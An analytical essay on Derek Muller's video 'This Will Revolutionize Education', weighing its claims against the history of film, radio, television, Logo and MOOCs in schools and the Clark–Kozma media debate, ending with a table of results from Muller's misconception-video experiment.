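# Derek Muller's "This Will Revolutionize Education" and the history of failed predictions about educational technology

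## What does the video argue, and where did the argument come from?

Derek Muller earned a doctorate in physics education at the University of Sydney in 2008 and runs the YouTube science channel Veritasium. For almost a century, people had predicted that some new technology, such as film, radio, television or the computer, would revolutionize education. In a seven-minute video published on the channel in early December 2014, Muller argued that all these predictions had failed. In his view, they failed because learning depends on what happens in the student's mind and because a teacher's work is mainly social. He has returned to the argument several times since, including in a 2025 lecture about AI.

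The video goes by two titles. Bloggers in December 2014 shared it as "This Will Revolutionize Education", which is also its first sentence. *Revolutions in Education* (Muller, 2022), the abstract of a conference talk, cites it as "The Most Persistent Myth" and dates it 2 December 2014. The episode database TheTVDB dates it 1 December in *The Most Persistent Myth* (2016), possibly because of a difference in time zones. According to the video's description, which Films For Action reproduces, Pierce Cook filmed and edited it, and Screen Australia, the Australian government's film funding agency, supported it through a program called Skip Ahead.

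### The argument in five steps

Muller's argument, in the transcript on the language-learning site VoiceTube, runs as follows.

1. People keep making the same prediction. Muller starts with Thomas Edison, who said in 1922 that film would largely replace textbooks, and goes on to radio in the 1930s, television in the 1950s and 60s, computers in the 1980s and videodiscs in the 1990s. His list for 2014 has smartboards, smartphones, tablets and MOOCs (massive open online courses, university-style courses on the internet that anyone can join). The promise of radio was that experts could speak to many classrooms at once, more cheaply, so that schools would need fewer skilled teachers. Muller calls this "a theme common to all of the proposed education revolutions".

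2. The prediction keeps failing. Much of life has changed radically in a hundred years, Muller says, but a single teacher still takes a group of students through a lesson, and "that is not what a revolution looks like". His most specific case comes from the 1980s. Researchers hoped that children who learned to move a turtle around a screen by writing a program would get better at reasoning about procedures in general. The children got better at programming the turtle, and their reasoning stayed where it was.

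3. No medium is better than another in itself. Muller asks the viewer to choose between two ways of explaining how the heart pumps blood: an animation with narration, or a set of still pictures with text. The animation looks like the obvious winner. But for decades researchers ran media-comparison studies, experiments that teach the same content through two media, such as a live and a televised lecture, and compare test scores. According to Muller, the well-controlled ones all found no significant difference. He offers two reasons in the case of the heart. An animation is fleeting, so viewers can miss things. It also moves the parts for them, which leaves them less to picture for themselves and so less to remember. What limits learning, on this account, is the thinking that a lesson prompts.

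4. Learning is social, and teachers guide it. If a teacher's job were to move information from one head into others, Muller says, teachers would indeed be obsolete. He thinks the explaining is secondary. A teacher has to make students want to learn, make each of them feel important, and hold them to account for doing the work.

5. So technology changes education gradually. Muller grants that students and teachers now work and communicate by computer, and that they watch videos in class and out of it. He calls this "an evolution, not a revolution", because education still rests on the dealings between teachers and students.

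Muller moves quickly from the second step to the third. He mentions a rival explanation, that school systems are huge bureaucracies and hard to change, but sets it aside without giving evidence against it. A history of failed predictions fits both explanations, since a bureaucracy could keep out a technology that worked.

The third step is also inconsistent. Muller says that all well-controlled studies find no difference, but a few sentences later he says that still pictures sometimes do better than animations. He then reports that words with pictures teach better than words alone. He could defend this last finding as being about design, since adding pictures to a text changes what the student sees. But the finding about still pictures is a clear exception, and "usually little difference" would have been a safer claim.

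A bigger problem is that the third step alone gives no reason to keep teachers. If a televised lecture teaches exactly as well as a live one, a school that wants to save money has a good reason to switch to television, which is roughly what the enthusiasts were proposing. The case against replacing teachers therefore depends on the fourth step, for which Muller cites no research in the video. He closes by saying that making a learner think "seems best achieved in a social environment", which may well be right but is the least supported part of his argument.

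### Which revolution does Muller deny?

"Revolutionize education" can mean at least four things. A technology might replace teachers or textbooks, change what happens in classrooms, help students learn more, or make education available to people who otherwise could not study.

Muller denies the first of these most directly. Edison predicted that textbooks would be replaced, and the hope for radio was that fewer skilled teachers would be needed. Muller spends the whole fourth step arguing that teachers do something a machine does not. He also denies that classroom practice had fundamentally changed by 2014, and his evidence is that one teacher with a group of students was still the norm.

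His position on how much students learn is more qualified. He thinks that better lesson design increases learning but a change of medium does not. He mentions that learners do better when a lesson combines words with pictures and leaves out anything extraneous, such as on-screen text that competes with the visuals. This offers some encouragement to anyone who wants to revolutionize education through good design.

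Muller says little about access to education. Neither of his explanations addresses it, because a person with no teacher is choosing between an online course and nothing, so a finding that the course is no better than a live lecture is irrelevant to them. The omission is odd for someone who gives away science lessons online, and one of the video's first critics noticed it.

### From the thesis to the video

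Muller wrote in the video's description that the ideas "have been percolating" since his PhD. His thesis, *Designing Effective Multimedia for Physics Education* (Muller, 2008), is a series of investigations into how to design multimedia that helps people learn physics, on topics including Newton's laws and quantum tunneling. By his account, the ideas were about six years old when the video came out.

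The thesis helps to explain Muller's complaint in the video that researchers spent so long asking which medium was best that they neglected how to use any of them to make students think. His own research addressed that neglected question. He built teaching materials, evaluated them, redesigned them and evaluated them again, partly because researchers had seldom tested the design principles of cognitive science outside the laboratory. One of the 2008 papers on Veritasium's *Publications* page is about improving what students learn from multimedia by including common misconceptions in it. The claim that media are interchangeable predates his research. The educational researcher Richard Clark argued in 1983 that media deliver instruction much as a truck delivers groceries.

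Muller has since put more emphasis on mental effort. In the 2014 video he mentions it almost in passing, as part of the explanation of why still pictures can match an animation. It was central to his 2025 lecture at the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian physics research center, which summarized his message as "effortful practice", including trying and failing, drives learning. In his 2022 talk, he used MOOCs as the recent example of a revolution that never came. He also criticized education research, where he saw incentives to invent new names for old ideas and a need for more replications in real classrooms.

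### The opposing view: "Digital Aristotle"

The description also mentions conversations with CGP Grey, another maker of explanatory videos on YouTube, whose view of the future of education "differs significantly" from Muller's. Grey set out that view in a 2012 video, "Digital Aristotle", which VoiceTube also transcribes.

Grey, who had worked as an educator in and out of schools, begins with the pace of lessons. A teacher explains things at the right speed for perhaps one student in the room. The rest are bored because they already understand, or lost because they lack something they should have learned earlier, and the curriculum moves on after the lesson regardless. Replacing the blackboard with a smartboard doesn't change this. Ideally every student would have a personal tutor, as Alexander the Great had Aristotle, but there are too few people to tutor every child, it would cost far too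 much, and most people are not as good at tutoring as Aristotle.

Grey argues that the internet removes the first obstacle because one good teacher can reach hundreds of thousands of students. Grey then raises the objection that Muller would build a video on two years later, that people said the same of radio and television. Grey answers that educational television is expensive to make, and even the best of it loses its place to dumber programs that earn more. On the internet, lessons keep getting cheaper to make and watch, so a man with paper and a marker in his bedroom can get a million views a month for almost nothing.

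Grey expected a program to turn this library of videos into a tutor. It would pick videos for each student, test what the student knows, and compare the results of different videos and tests to find out what works best. Grey thought Khan Academy, the free online teaching site, was already building parts of it. Some people thought such software would free teachers to help children with projects. Grey thought this might happen for a while but didn't expect it to last, because the program would eventually have a better picture of each student than the teacher did. Grey expected schools to survive, because parents have to work and children have to grow into civilized adults, but with "far fewer teachers working in them doing far less".

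In the video, Muller describes a "universal teaching machine" that gives each student lessons at their own pace and instant personal feedback, without the "meddlesome and expensive teacher", and asks whether the claims sound familiar. Later he brings up the complaint that a classroom lesson moves at the right pace for only one student, and replies that this view makes sense only if teaching means handing out facts.

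This is an incomplete reply to Grey. Media-comparison studies hold the content equal and change the medium. A program of the kind Grey describes changes the content, because students with different gaps in their knowledge see different explanations and answer different questions. A finding of no difference between a film and a lecture is therefore little evidence about how well such a program would work. Muller's own standard is whether a program gets students to think, and this kind might. Muller also does not discuss Grey's explanation of why radio and television failed, which is that they were too expensive and commerce crowded out the lessons.

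Grey leaves out motivation. He assumes that a student who gets the right lesson at the right moment will do the work, while Muller assumes that most students will not, at least without a person who expects it of them. This is probably their real disagreement, and neither offers evidence on it. Fryer (2015) sided with Muller in *Students Need Teacher Relationships Not Just Adaptive Software & Videos*, calling some of Grey's assumptions "flawed and dangerous" and arguing that students need relationships with their teachers both to learn and to grow as individuals.

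### How people received it

Larry Cuban, a historian of school reform who had also been a high school teacher and a district superintendent, was an early admirer of the video. He found it through a reader's website and wrote a blog post about it, also titled *This Will Revolutionize Education*, in which he said he was "startled by its accuracy, brevity, and elan". He had been writing about similar high-tech dreams for decades, and he most valued the video's point that teachers matter for more than conveying information, a job he thought new technologies did superbly. The copy of the post on the website of the National Education Policy Center (NEPC), a research center at the University of Colorado, is undated, but it appears in the series just before his year-end predictions, so it probably dates from December 2014.

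Muller's argument was well timed, because enthusiasm for MOOCs had already cooled. In the fall of 2011, Cuban had enrolled in a Stanford MOOC on artificial intelligence with more than 160,000 other students, but he fell behind and dropped out. He reported in a post on the NEPC site that only 14 percent completed the course. At the end of 2014, Cuban's *Predictions about Technology in K-12 and Higher Education for 2025* placed MOOCs in the "Trough of Disillusionment", the slump that follows inflated hopes in a well-known model of how people respond to new technology. Cuban added that many teachers used the new devices in class and for planning lessons, grading and writing to parents, which is close to what Muller meant by evolution.

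The conservative magazine National Review also recommended the video to its readers, highlighting the idea that engaged teachers who demand a lot of their students matter more than how students receive the information.

Swaroop Raju was a more surprising ally, because he had co-founded eduCanon, a company whose software puts questions into online videos. In a guest article for *Education Week* that December, *This is the Technology Idea That Will Revolutionize Education*, he conceded that technology never would. He then used Muller's conclusion to make a case for his product. He argued that if students get explanations from videos, which they can pause and rewind, the teacher has more class time for individual students, and the answers to the embedded questions show who has understood. Raju took his criteria for technology that could make a large difference from Grey: it should be cheap,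 adaptable to each student and of high quality. One commenter thought that Raju's proposal still put too much emphasis on transmitting information, and wanted the students to make the videos.

Other readers agreed with Muller but adjusted the claim. *Whatever happened to the education revolution?* (2014), a blog post of 5 December that credits the argument to the editor, Cook, compared change in education to a glacier, which moves slowly but can leave the land beneath it unrecognizable. This is a fair objection to the contrast between evolution and revolution, which confuses how fast something changes with how much it changes. The same post observed that technology lets groups study together who could never meet in person. Learning can therefore be social without happening in a classroom. *This Will Revolutionize Education* (2015), a post on a University of Edinburgh course blog, connected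 the video with the education researcher Sian Bayne's criticism of the phrase "technology-enhanced learning". It proposed "Digitally Facilitated Education" instead, arguing that technology can remove barriers without improving learning itself.

The most substantial objection came in a comment on a Seattle schools blog post, *This Will Revolutionize Education* (2014). The commenter, HIMSmom, doubted that learning is inherently social. She granted that plenty of students need someone to inspire them, but said that others arrive already eager, and that a teacher can limit these students because what they learn on their own does not fit the lesson plan. She agreed that animations and videos in themselves would change little for them, but thought they would benefit greatly from access to full texts and detailed courses at any level and speed, since good, current textbooks used to be hard to get.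 She called this a "mini-revolution" and did not expect it to transform education as a whole.

Another reader, Benjamin Leis, replied that Muller would hardly disagree, since he makes educational videos for a living, and that the argument was about the system as a whole and allowed for exceptions. This defense is reasonable, but it narrows Muller's claim that learning rests on social interaction, which he didn't limit to schools or to most students. If the claim allows for exceptions, as Leis suggests, Muller can't use it to rule out large gains for people who study on their own.

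## Were the predictions really made, and did they fail?

Most of the predictions on Muller's list are real, although some enthusiasts expected less than he suggests. Nearly all the predictions were wrong about what schools would look like. They were more accurate about who could get an education, and in a few places broadcast lessons taught children a good deal.

### Film

Thomas Edison's prediction about film comes first on Muller's list, as on most lists of this kind. Edison made it in an interview with the journalist Hugh Weir for the November 1922 issue of the American magazine McClure's. He told Weir that the greatest mission of the motion picture was to make people happy, and after that to educate them. He believed that film would "revolutionize our educational system" and replace most or all school textbooks within a few years. He put the efficiency of schoolbooks at about two percent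 and thought film could reach one hundred, but he didn't explain what he was measuring.

Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025), a post on a history blog, traces how Edison's line reached modern readers. Wise (1939) quoted it among other enthusiastic forecasts in *Motion Pictures as an Aid in Teaching American History*. Cuban (1986) took it from Wise to open a chapter of *Teachers and Machines*, a history of classroom technology since 1920, and most later writers have copied Cuban, including Houston, in *[Insert technology here] will revolutionize education*. Houston also found a suspiciously similar line attributed to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, with "teaching machines" in place of the motion picture and teachers in place of textbooks. Other writers had repeated this line, but Houston couldn't find it in Skinner's publications from 1968, the year people cite for it.

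In his lecture on AI, *What Everyone Gets Wrong About AI and Learning*, Muller (2025) recalled Edison as saying "something like" 2 percent for textbooks and 98 percent for film, but the second figure should be 100 percent.

Edison's 1922 remark was one of many. In 1912 he told the Saturday Evening Post that he meant to do away with schoolbooks. In a July 1913 interview, which also ran in newspapers as *Edison Peers Into the Future of the Film*, he said that books would "soon be obsolete in the public schools" and that the school system would change completely within ten years. By the spring of 1922 he was more cautious, telling Photoplay that the educational picture would come "about ten years from now, maybe", because school boards, teachers and textbook publishers stood in the way. *Ten Years from Now*, a notice in The Educational Screen, a magazine about films for teaching, welcomed his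 new moderation and called his old claim a "pompous absurdity". Six months later, in McClure's, Edison shortened his estimate to "a few years".

In the last of these interviews, Edison complained that entertainment had won, and that he had lost interest in making films when "the educators failed to respond". He predicted that in ten years the textbook as the main means of teaching would be as obsolete as the horse and carriage. Lapham's Quarterly, which reprints the text as *Missed Opportunity*, dates it to 1921, but Muninn found it in a February 1925 issue of Collier's. The ten-year deadline Edison set in 1913 had therefore already passed when he set a new one for 1935.

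Keeler (2012), in *John Collier, Thomas Edison, and the Educational Promotion of Moving Pictures*, showed that Edison gave many of the earlier interviews to promote his Home Kinetoscope, a cheap portable projector, and its catalog of films. He told Harper's Weekly in 1911 that a school could rent a set of films for eight dollars a week, and added that eight dollars wouldn't hire much of a teacher. But he mainly wanted film to replace textbooks, and he thought it would make the teacher's work less monotonous. Gaycken (2012) suggests that Edison's prediction of a classroom aid was sometimes amplified into one about replacing textbooks. That may be true of some headlines, but Edison often made the stronger prediction himself.

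Not everyone believed Edison at the time. In 1913 he invited educators to his laboratory to see the films, and most liked what they saw. But the philosopher John Dewey worried that film might slow the introduction of activities "in which children themselves actually do things", which is close to what Muller would say about animations a century later.

Schools did use film, but only as an occasional extra, and they kept their textbooks. Edison blamed educators, which is close to the explanation that Muller sets aside. Edison sold projectors, so blaming educators also suited his business interests.

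### Radio and television in the classroom

In the 2025 lecture, Muller described the promise of radio more bluntly than in the video, as letting schools replace their teachers with something like babysitters. Some people did speculate along these lines, but those who made the programs tended to be more careful. Benjamin Darrow, who founded the Ohio School of the Air, called his book *Radio the Assistant Teacher* (Darrow, 1932). The idea of turning the world into "a single schoolroom" appears in its foreword, but only as a first thought. William Levenson, who ran a radio station in Cleveland, saw radio as a useful tool, writing in 1945 that portable radios should be "integrated into school life" alongside blackboards, according to EduTech Debate. Cleveland had by then tried teaching third-grade arithmetic with a master teacher on the air and a classroom teacher following a matching outline.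 A speaker in *Education by Radio* (1932) reported that children taught this way did better than others.

Radio failed even by the modest standard. Cuban quotes a six-year study that concluded in 1943 that radio had spread quickly through American homes but remained "a stepchild in education". By 1976 about a tenth of the country's 8,000 radio stations were educational, but Suppes and Searle's *Survey of the Instructional Use of Radio, Television, and Computers* found that these stations gave relatively little airtime to direct instruction.

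Wisconsin was the largest local exception. The state university started a School of the Air in 1931, aimed at one-room country schools whose teachers had no training in music or art. According to the forms teachers used to sign up their classes, it enrolled about a quarter of the state's elementary pupils in the late 1930s and more than half by 1960.

Television had more money behind it. The Ford Foundation paid for much of its early use in American schools, partly to relieve a severe shortage of teachers. The boldest trial was in American Samoa, a US territory, where the government rebuilt the whole school system around television in 1964. It planned about 200 televised lessons a week, each with worksheets and tests. According to Hack Education (2015), officials asked for about $2.6 million for the television system and $3.2 million for new schools in a single year, and Congress granted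 most of it. Hack Education also reports that nobody seriously considered giving the existing teachers better training. President Lyndon Johnson was impressed and supported a similar project in El Salvador. Nine years in, *ITV in American Samoa*, a UNESCO account, reported some improvement in English, resistance in the upper grades and a very high cost per pupil. There was too little data for a proper evaluation.

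One reason teachers used these machines so little, Cuban argues, is that people outside the classroom chose them. Television, he writes, "was hurled at teachers". A textbook or a chalkboard is simple, and a teacher can start or stop using it at any point in a lesson, while a broadcast runs on a fixed schedule. Teachers did adopt new tools that helped with something they had already decided to do. Many also thought that learning depended on their relationship with the children, and disliked any machine that interfered with it.

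That last point supports Muller, but the rest of Cuban's explanation concerns schedules, equipment and who makes the decisions, which have little to do with how the mind learns. His history is also limited as evidence about learning, because he mostly measured whether teachers used a technology. If a film was never shown, we can't tell whether children would have learned from it. To find out, we need cases where schools did use a broadcast, day after day.

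### Three cases where broadcasting taught at scale

In 1976 a Stanford team tested daily radio lessons in mathematics for first graders in Nicaragua. *Formal Evaluation of the 1976 First-Grade Instructional Program*, by Searle, Matthews and colleagues, describes the trial. The team assigned schools at random, with 30 classes using the radio lessons and 24 continuing as usual. Each lesson lasted about 25 minutes and included 40 to 50 exercises, and the children answered aloud or on worksheets about four times a minute. Afterwards the teacher led further activities from a printed guide. The teachers had six hours of training and almost no supervision, and 11 of the 30 radio classes used the lessons irregularly.

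At the end of the year, the children in the radio classes answered 65.6 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 40.6 percent in the other classes. This very large difference calls for some caution, because the team that made the lessons also wrote the test, and the main activity in the ordinary classes was often copying sums from the chalkboard. The radio classes also scored 22 percentage points higher on basic concepts such as taller and shorter, which the lessons did not teach, so part of their lead may come from something else, such as practice at following spoken instructions. But on the other two topics that the lessons left out, the groups were about level in multiplication, and the ordinary classes did better on the one geometry question. The trial can't separate the effect of radio from that of the worksheets and the guide, but schools got all of these together. By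 1978 the lessons were reaching about 10,000 pupils in more than 300 classrooms (Galda, Gonzalez and colleagues, 1979, *Application of Radio to Teaching Elementary Mathematics in a Developing Country*).

Muller could reasonably argue that this case supports his view, because children who answer four questions a minute are thinking, and he says thinking is what matters. But radio still greatly raised what the children learned, and Muller leaves the case out of his history.

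Mexico went further and replaced most of the teachers with television in its telesecundarias, lower secondary schools that began in the late 1960s. Pupils watch a 15-minute broadcast in each subject and then do about 35 minutes of classwork. One teacher covers every subject, whereas an ordinary school would have six to eight specialists for the class. Telesecundarias cost about half as much per pupil to run, and around 1.4 million pupils attend them, a fifth of all Mexican children at that level.

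Fabregas and Navarro-Sola (2025), in *Scaling Education to Marginalized Populations*, estimated the long-term effects of these schools. The government opened them at different times in different areas between 1980 and 2000, so the researchers could compare people who were of school age before and after the schools arrived, in areas that got many of them and areas that got few. In areas that got many, people were 8 percentage points more likely to finish lower secondary school, had 0.4 more years of schooling, and earned 8 percent more per hour as adults. Most of the pupils would otherwise not have been in school, so this is mainly evidence about access. Any decent school might have done the same for them if the government had been able to staff one.

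Borghesan and Vasey (2024), in *The Marginal Returns to Distance Education*, compared telesecundarias with ordinary secondary schools. After accounting for how families choose schools, they estimated that the average student would gain significantly in both math and Spanish from a year in a telesecundaria. This suggests that cutting the number of teachers need not harm learning. However, the teacher who remains still leads the discussion, answers questions and grades the work.

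The third case, Sesame Street, involved no school or teacher. When the program began in 1969, some American cities carried it on a VHF channel, which most sets received well, and others on UHF, which many did not. Kearney and Levine (2019), in *Early Childhood Education by Television*, used this accidental difference in reception to compare children who were of preschool age at the time. Those in areas with good reception were more likely to be in the right grade for their age, and the effect was clearest for boys. School Library Journal's *Early "Sesame Street" Boosted Kids' Learning* reports that boys' chance of falling behind was 16 percent lower. The estimates for later education and earnings are too imprecise to show whether the benefit lasted. Mares and Pan (2013), who combined studies of the program's international versions, found gains in knowledge and social attitudes in both richer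 and poorer countries.

An earlier draft of the American study was titled *Early Childhood Education by MOOC* (Kearney and Levine, 2016). The comparison is apt because the program offered free lessons to anyone with a signal. But small children needed no persuading to watch it, so Muller's doubts about motivation apply much more to algebra than to this program.

### Computers and the Logo turtle

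Muller's example from the 1980s is Logo, a programming language for children that Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, helped create. A child types commands such as "forward 50" and "right 90", and a turtle on the screen moves and draws a line behind it. To draw a house, the child has to break the task into parts, predict what each command will do and find the mistake if the roof comes out sideways. Papert hoped this would teach children to think about their own thinking. He hoped for more drastic change in schools, and said in a 1984 magazine interview that Cuban quotes, "I think the computer will blow up the school."

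Roy Pea and Midian Kurland ran the best-known test, reported in *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills* (1984). They gave children a list of classroom chores, such as watering the plants and wiping the blackboard, and asked them to plan the shortest route for doing them all. Children who had spent a year with Logo planned no better than children who hadn't.

Muller's account of this research is fair but oversimplified. He says that the children became proficient at programming the turtle and that nothing carried over. But many of the children in these early studies never became good programmers, because their teachers had mostly let them explore on their own, so they had little skill to transfer. In a 1988 study, David Klahr and Sharon Carver taught children an explicit method for finding errors in Logo programs, and the children also got better at correcting written directions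 that had nothing to do with computers.

Later evidence is more favorable still. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer et al., 2019) combined 105 studies of whether learning to program improves other skills. On skills outside programming, such as mathematics and reasoning, people who learned to program scored on average 0.47 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups (the standard deviation measures how spread out scores are). The benefit was smaller when the comparison group received some other form of teaching, so part of it may come from extra instruction of any kind. Muller was right that Logo did not produce better thinkers in general, but the research is better described as showing that transfer to other skills is usually modest and depends on the teaching than as showing no transfer.

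Cuban (1997) reported in *High-Tech Schools and Low-Tech Teaching* that most American pupils spent less than an hour a week at a computer. That is no longer true. After the school closures of 2020, most districts gave every pupil a laptop or tablet. Measured by use, at least, computers eventually became established in classrooms as film and radio never did, so a verdict in 1997 would have been premature.

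Muller quotes a forecast from the 1990s that videodiscs, which looked like oversized DVDs, would revolutionize the classroom, and he remembers using them in high school. Other formats soon replaced them, so their disappearance is weak evidence about video in teaching.

### MOOCs

The forecasts for MOOCs were as bold as Edison's. Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford computer scientist, co-taught the artificial intelligence course that Cuban dropped out of, and then founded the online course company Udacity. In 2012, which The New York Times called "The Year of the MOOC", he told Wired that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education. By late 2013 he was calling his own courses "a lousy product".

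*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined all the MOOCs Harvard and MIT ran on the edX platform from 2012 to 2018. About half of registrants never opened the course. In 2017–18 only about 3 percent of participants finished, and the rate had been falling. This isn't comparable to a college dropout rate, because signing up is free. Among those who had paid for a certificate, 46 percent finished. The finding about access is more damaging, because the hope had been to reach people without universities nearby, but most learners, including most new ones, lived in affluent countries.

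The large providers have survived by changing their business. The consulting firm Accenture bought Udacity in 2024 to train companies' staff. The company 2U, which had paid $800 million for edX in 2021, went through bankruptcy in 2024 and continued under private ownership. Coursera, the largest, had about 190 million registered learners in 2025 and earned its money from professional certificates, degrees and training for employers. In December 2025 it agreed to merge with Udemy, a marketplace for courses in practical skills. The industry has many customers, mostly adults who already have some education. Thrun's deadline is 2062, but nothing so far suggests that the number of universities is about to fall to ten.

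### What follows from a list of failures?

Muller chose his six cases, from film to MOOCs, because somebody had announced a revolution that then didn't come. His history is persuasive partly because of this repetition, since after six disappointments it seems naive to believe the next forecast. A fair count would instead start from all the technologies that people brought into schools, including those that stayed.

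The printed textbook and the blackboard succeeded so well that hardly anyone now thinks of them as technology. Cuban points out that even teaching a whole class at once was a nineteenth-century innovation. So the single teacher with a group of students, which Muller treats as proof that nothing has changed, is a reform that spread almost everywhere. If a reform succeeds completely, people a century later assume school was always that way and leave the reform off the list.

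Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It is a standard way to estimate the chance that the next trial succeeds when we know only the record so far. The rule divides the number of successes plus one by the number of trials plus two. After six failures and no successes, the estimated chance for the seventh technology is 1/8, or about 13 percent. Counting the textbook and the blackboard as successes raises it to 3/10. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the rule treats all the cases as alike and someone else would count them differently. But including the two omitted cases more than doubles the estimate, and even the lower one is well above zero.

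The record is better evidence about the forecasters than about their products. Edison was selling projectors and Thrun was starting a company, and both gave dates or numbers they couldn't have known. We should give little weight to predictions of a revolution in education from people with a product to sell. That doesn't mean the product is bad, since Edison would have made the same prediction about a good one.

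A defender of Muller can reply that broadcasting succeeded mostly by widening access, and changed little in ordinary classrooms that had a trained teacher. Telesecundarias gave a school to children who had none, Sesame Street reached children before they started school, and the Wisconsin broadcasts brought music and art to country schools that couldn't teach them. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola note a similar pattern in the wider research. Technology tends to look good in poorer countries, where it is compared with weak teaching or none, and worse in rich countries, where it is compared with good in-person teaching.

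This reply is mostly right, and it successfully defends Muller's claim about classroom practice in places with enough good teachers. But it doesn't apply to Nicaragua, where children who were already in school with a teacher learned far more mathematics once they had radio lessons. It also doesn't make access a minor benefit, because far more children lack a good teacher than the video's familiar classroom suggests.

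## Is it true that the medium does not matter and the teacher does?

Muller would credit the large arithmetic gains in Nicaragua to the thinking the lessons prompted, not to radio itself. The idea that a medium has no effect of its own goes back to a dispute among educational researchers that began in 1983.

### The grocery truck

That year Richard Clark published the review of media-comparison studies in which he compared media to grocery trucks. He knew that many studies had favored the newer medium, but he thought something else had usually changed along with it, such as the teaching method or the care that went into the lessons.

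Some of his best evidence came from comparisons of computer-based and ordinary college courses. Researchers report such results as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. With an effect size of 0.5, the average student in the higher-scoring group does better than about 69 percent of the other group. The effect size favored the computer version by about 0.5 when different teachers taught the two versions of a course, but by only 0.13 when one teacher planned and taught both. So most of the apparent benefit of computers probably came from differences between the teachers and their lessons.

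Clark's critics replied that media have special abilities, such as film's ability to zoom in on a detail. In *Media will never influence learning*, Clark (1994) answered that many other ways of drawing attention to a detail work equally well. He then issued what is known as the replaceability challenge, asking his colleagues to find a single case in which no other medium could produce similar learning for the same student and task. He argued that if another medium can replace the first with similar results, the cause must be something the two have in common.

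Muller's own version, from 2008, is the equivalence principle, which holds that designers can make different media prompt the same thinking and so the same learning. In his example, a student should learn the same from a book and a film if both lead the student through the same thoughts.

Robert Kozma was Clark's main opponent. In *Will Media Influence Learning?* (1994), he suggested that if researchers had found no relationship between media and learning, perhaps nobody had made one yet. He described a medium by the symbols it can present, such as speech, text or moving pictures, and by what it can do with them. A computer, unlike a book, can take a student's input and show what follows from it.

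One of Kozma's two examples was ThinkerTools, a program for teaching Newton's laws. Students push a dot around the screen with a joystick and try to hit a target at a given speed. The dot leaves marks at equal time intervals, so wider gaps show faster motion. After two months of daily lessons, 42 sixth graders predicted the effects of forces better than high school students who had just studied mechanics from a textbook. Kozma thought the moving dot helped because beginners' mental pictures of motion are often wrong.

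But the program came with a whole course, in which the sixth graders also made predictions, ran experiments in pairs, and debated which laws explained their results. So the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from the computer. Clark could add that a teacher could show much the same motion using pucks on an air table and a flashing light.

Kozma's other example supports Clark even more strongly. In the Jasper Woodbury series, students watch a videodisc story about a man who buys a boat with broken lights and must work out whether he can get home before sunset. One group solved this problem with a teacher's guidance, going back through the video for the facts they needed. The other group watched the same video but then practiced ordinary word problems. On a new video problem, the guided group averaged 58 percent and the other group 29 percent. Both groups watched the video,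 so the difference must have come from how they used it.

Clark made the stronger argument about the evidence, but his challenge is almost impossible to meet because a person with enough money and patience could imitate nearly anything a computer does. But schools have to choose among the lessons they can afford, and an inexpensive simulation may have no affordable substitute.

### What the comparisons found

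Muller's main example in the 2025 lecture is a set of studies from the 1950s in which one class watched a lecture live and another watched it next door on closed-circuit television. The two groups learned about equally well, which Muller found unsurprising because they had almost the same experience. The studies are also a weak test of what television can do, because the screen showed only a person lecturing.

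In a wider count, published in 1967, Godwin Chu and Wilbur Schramm tallied 421 comparisons of televised and conventional teaching. They found no significant difference in 308, an advantage for television in 63, and an advantage for conventional teaching in 50. If television never made any difference, chance alone would produce about 21 significant results at the usual threshold, but there were 113. So some televised lessons were probably better than the alternative and others worse, in roughly equal numbers. That fits the view that the lesson matters more than the medium, but it doesn't fit Muller's statement that the well-controlled studies all found no difference, unless all 113 were badly controlled.

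A finding of "no significant difference" also doesn't prove that there is no difference. A study needs about 400 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, and many studies were much smaller. Lockee, Moore and Burton, in *Old Concerns with New Distance Education Research*, add that these comparisons treat the medium as the only thing that varies, when many variables together make teaching effective. Researchers who keep two lessons identical may remove whatever the new medium does well, but if they let the lessons differ, they can't tell what caused the result.

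The evidence on animation is less favorable to Muller. Höffler and Leutner (2007) combined 26 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average advantage of 0.37 standard deviations for animations over still pictures. The advantage was about 1.06 when people were learning a physical procedure, and it disappeared when the animation was only decorative. However, Kim and colleagues (2007) found that children understood how a bicycle pump works equally well from still and animated graphics.

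Moving pictures help most when the movement is the thing to learn, which is roughly what Kozma would predict. Muller's explanation of why still pictures can match an animation may be correct for some lessons, but it doesn't hold on average, and the beating heart in his video looks like a case where animation should help.

### If media are equivalent, why not use the cheapest?

If media teach equally well, a school has good reason to choose the cheapest. The video doesn't discuss this, but Clark did from the beginning. In 1983, right after the grocery comparison, he wrote that the choice of vehicle "might influence the cost or extent of distributing instruction". In 1994 he made it a rule that when two media teach equally well, "we must always choose the less expensive way to achieve a learning goal". He also accepted that some media are more efficient than others for certain learners and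 tasks, in a passage quoted in EduTech Wiki's *The media debate*.

Clark's theory therefore predicts that a new medium could matter a lot by making the same teaching cheaper and available to more people. Mexico's telesecundarias are an example.

### Muller's own experiments

In his own research, Muller studied whether a video teaches more when it brings up mistakes students typically make. It might not, because discussing mistakes makes a video longer and gives viewers more to keep track of. This should increase cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory, and much of the research on multimedia had recommended keeping lessons concise.

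In a study on teaching quantum tunneling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it seems to lack the energy to cross, some students watched a plain explanation. Others watched a dialogue between a student and a tutor that brought up common misconceptions. The dialogue group averaged 9.1 on the test afterwards, and the explanation group averaged 6.8.

*Saying the wrong thing* (Muller, Bewes and colleagues, 2008) reports the larger experiment, on Newton's first and second laws. First-year physics students at the University of Sydney answered 26 multiple-choice questions on a website, watched one of four videos assigned at random, and answered the same questions again. All four videos contained the same correct physics.

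In the part about juggling, the plain exposition states that once the ball has left the hand, gravity is the only force on it. The refutation adds that many people imagine an upward force that stays with the ball and dies away, and explains why there isn't one. In the dialogue, a student believes in this force, and a tutor asks why the ball doesn't stay at the top if the forces balance there. A fourth video, the extended exposition, adds interesting material that the test didn't cover, to make the plain exposition as long as the dialogue.

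| Video | Length (min:sec) | Students | Average gain (out of 26) | Standard deviation of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposition | 7:02 | 91 | 1.77 | 2.65 |
| Extended exposition | 11:22 | 95 | 2.41 | 3.72 |
| Refutation | 9:33 | 86 | 4.41 | 4.01 |
| Dialogue | 11:22 | 92 | 4.77 | 4.59 |

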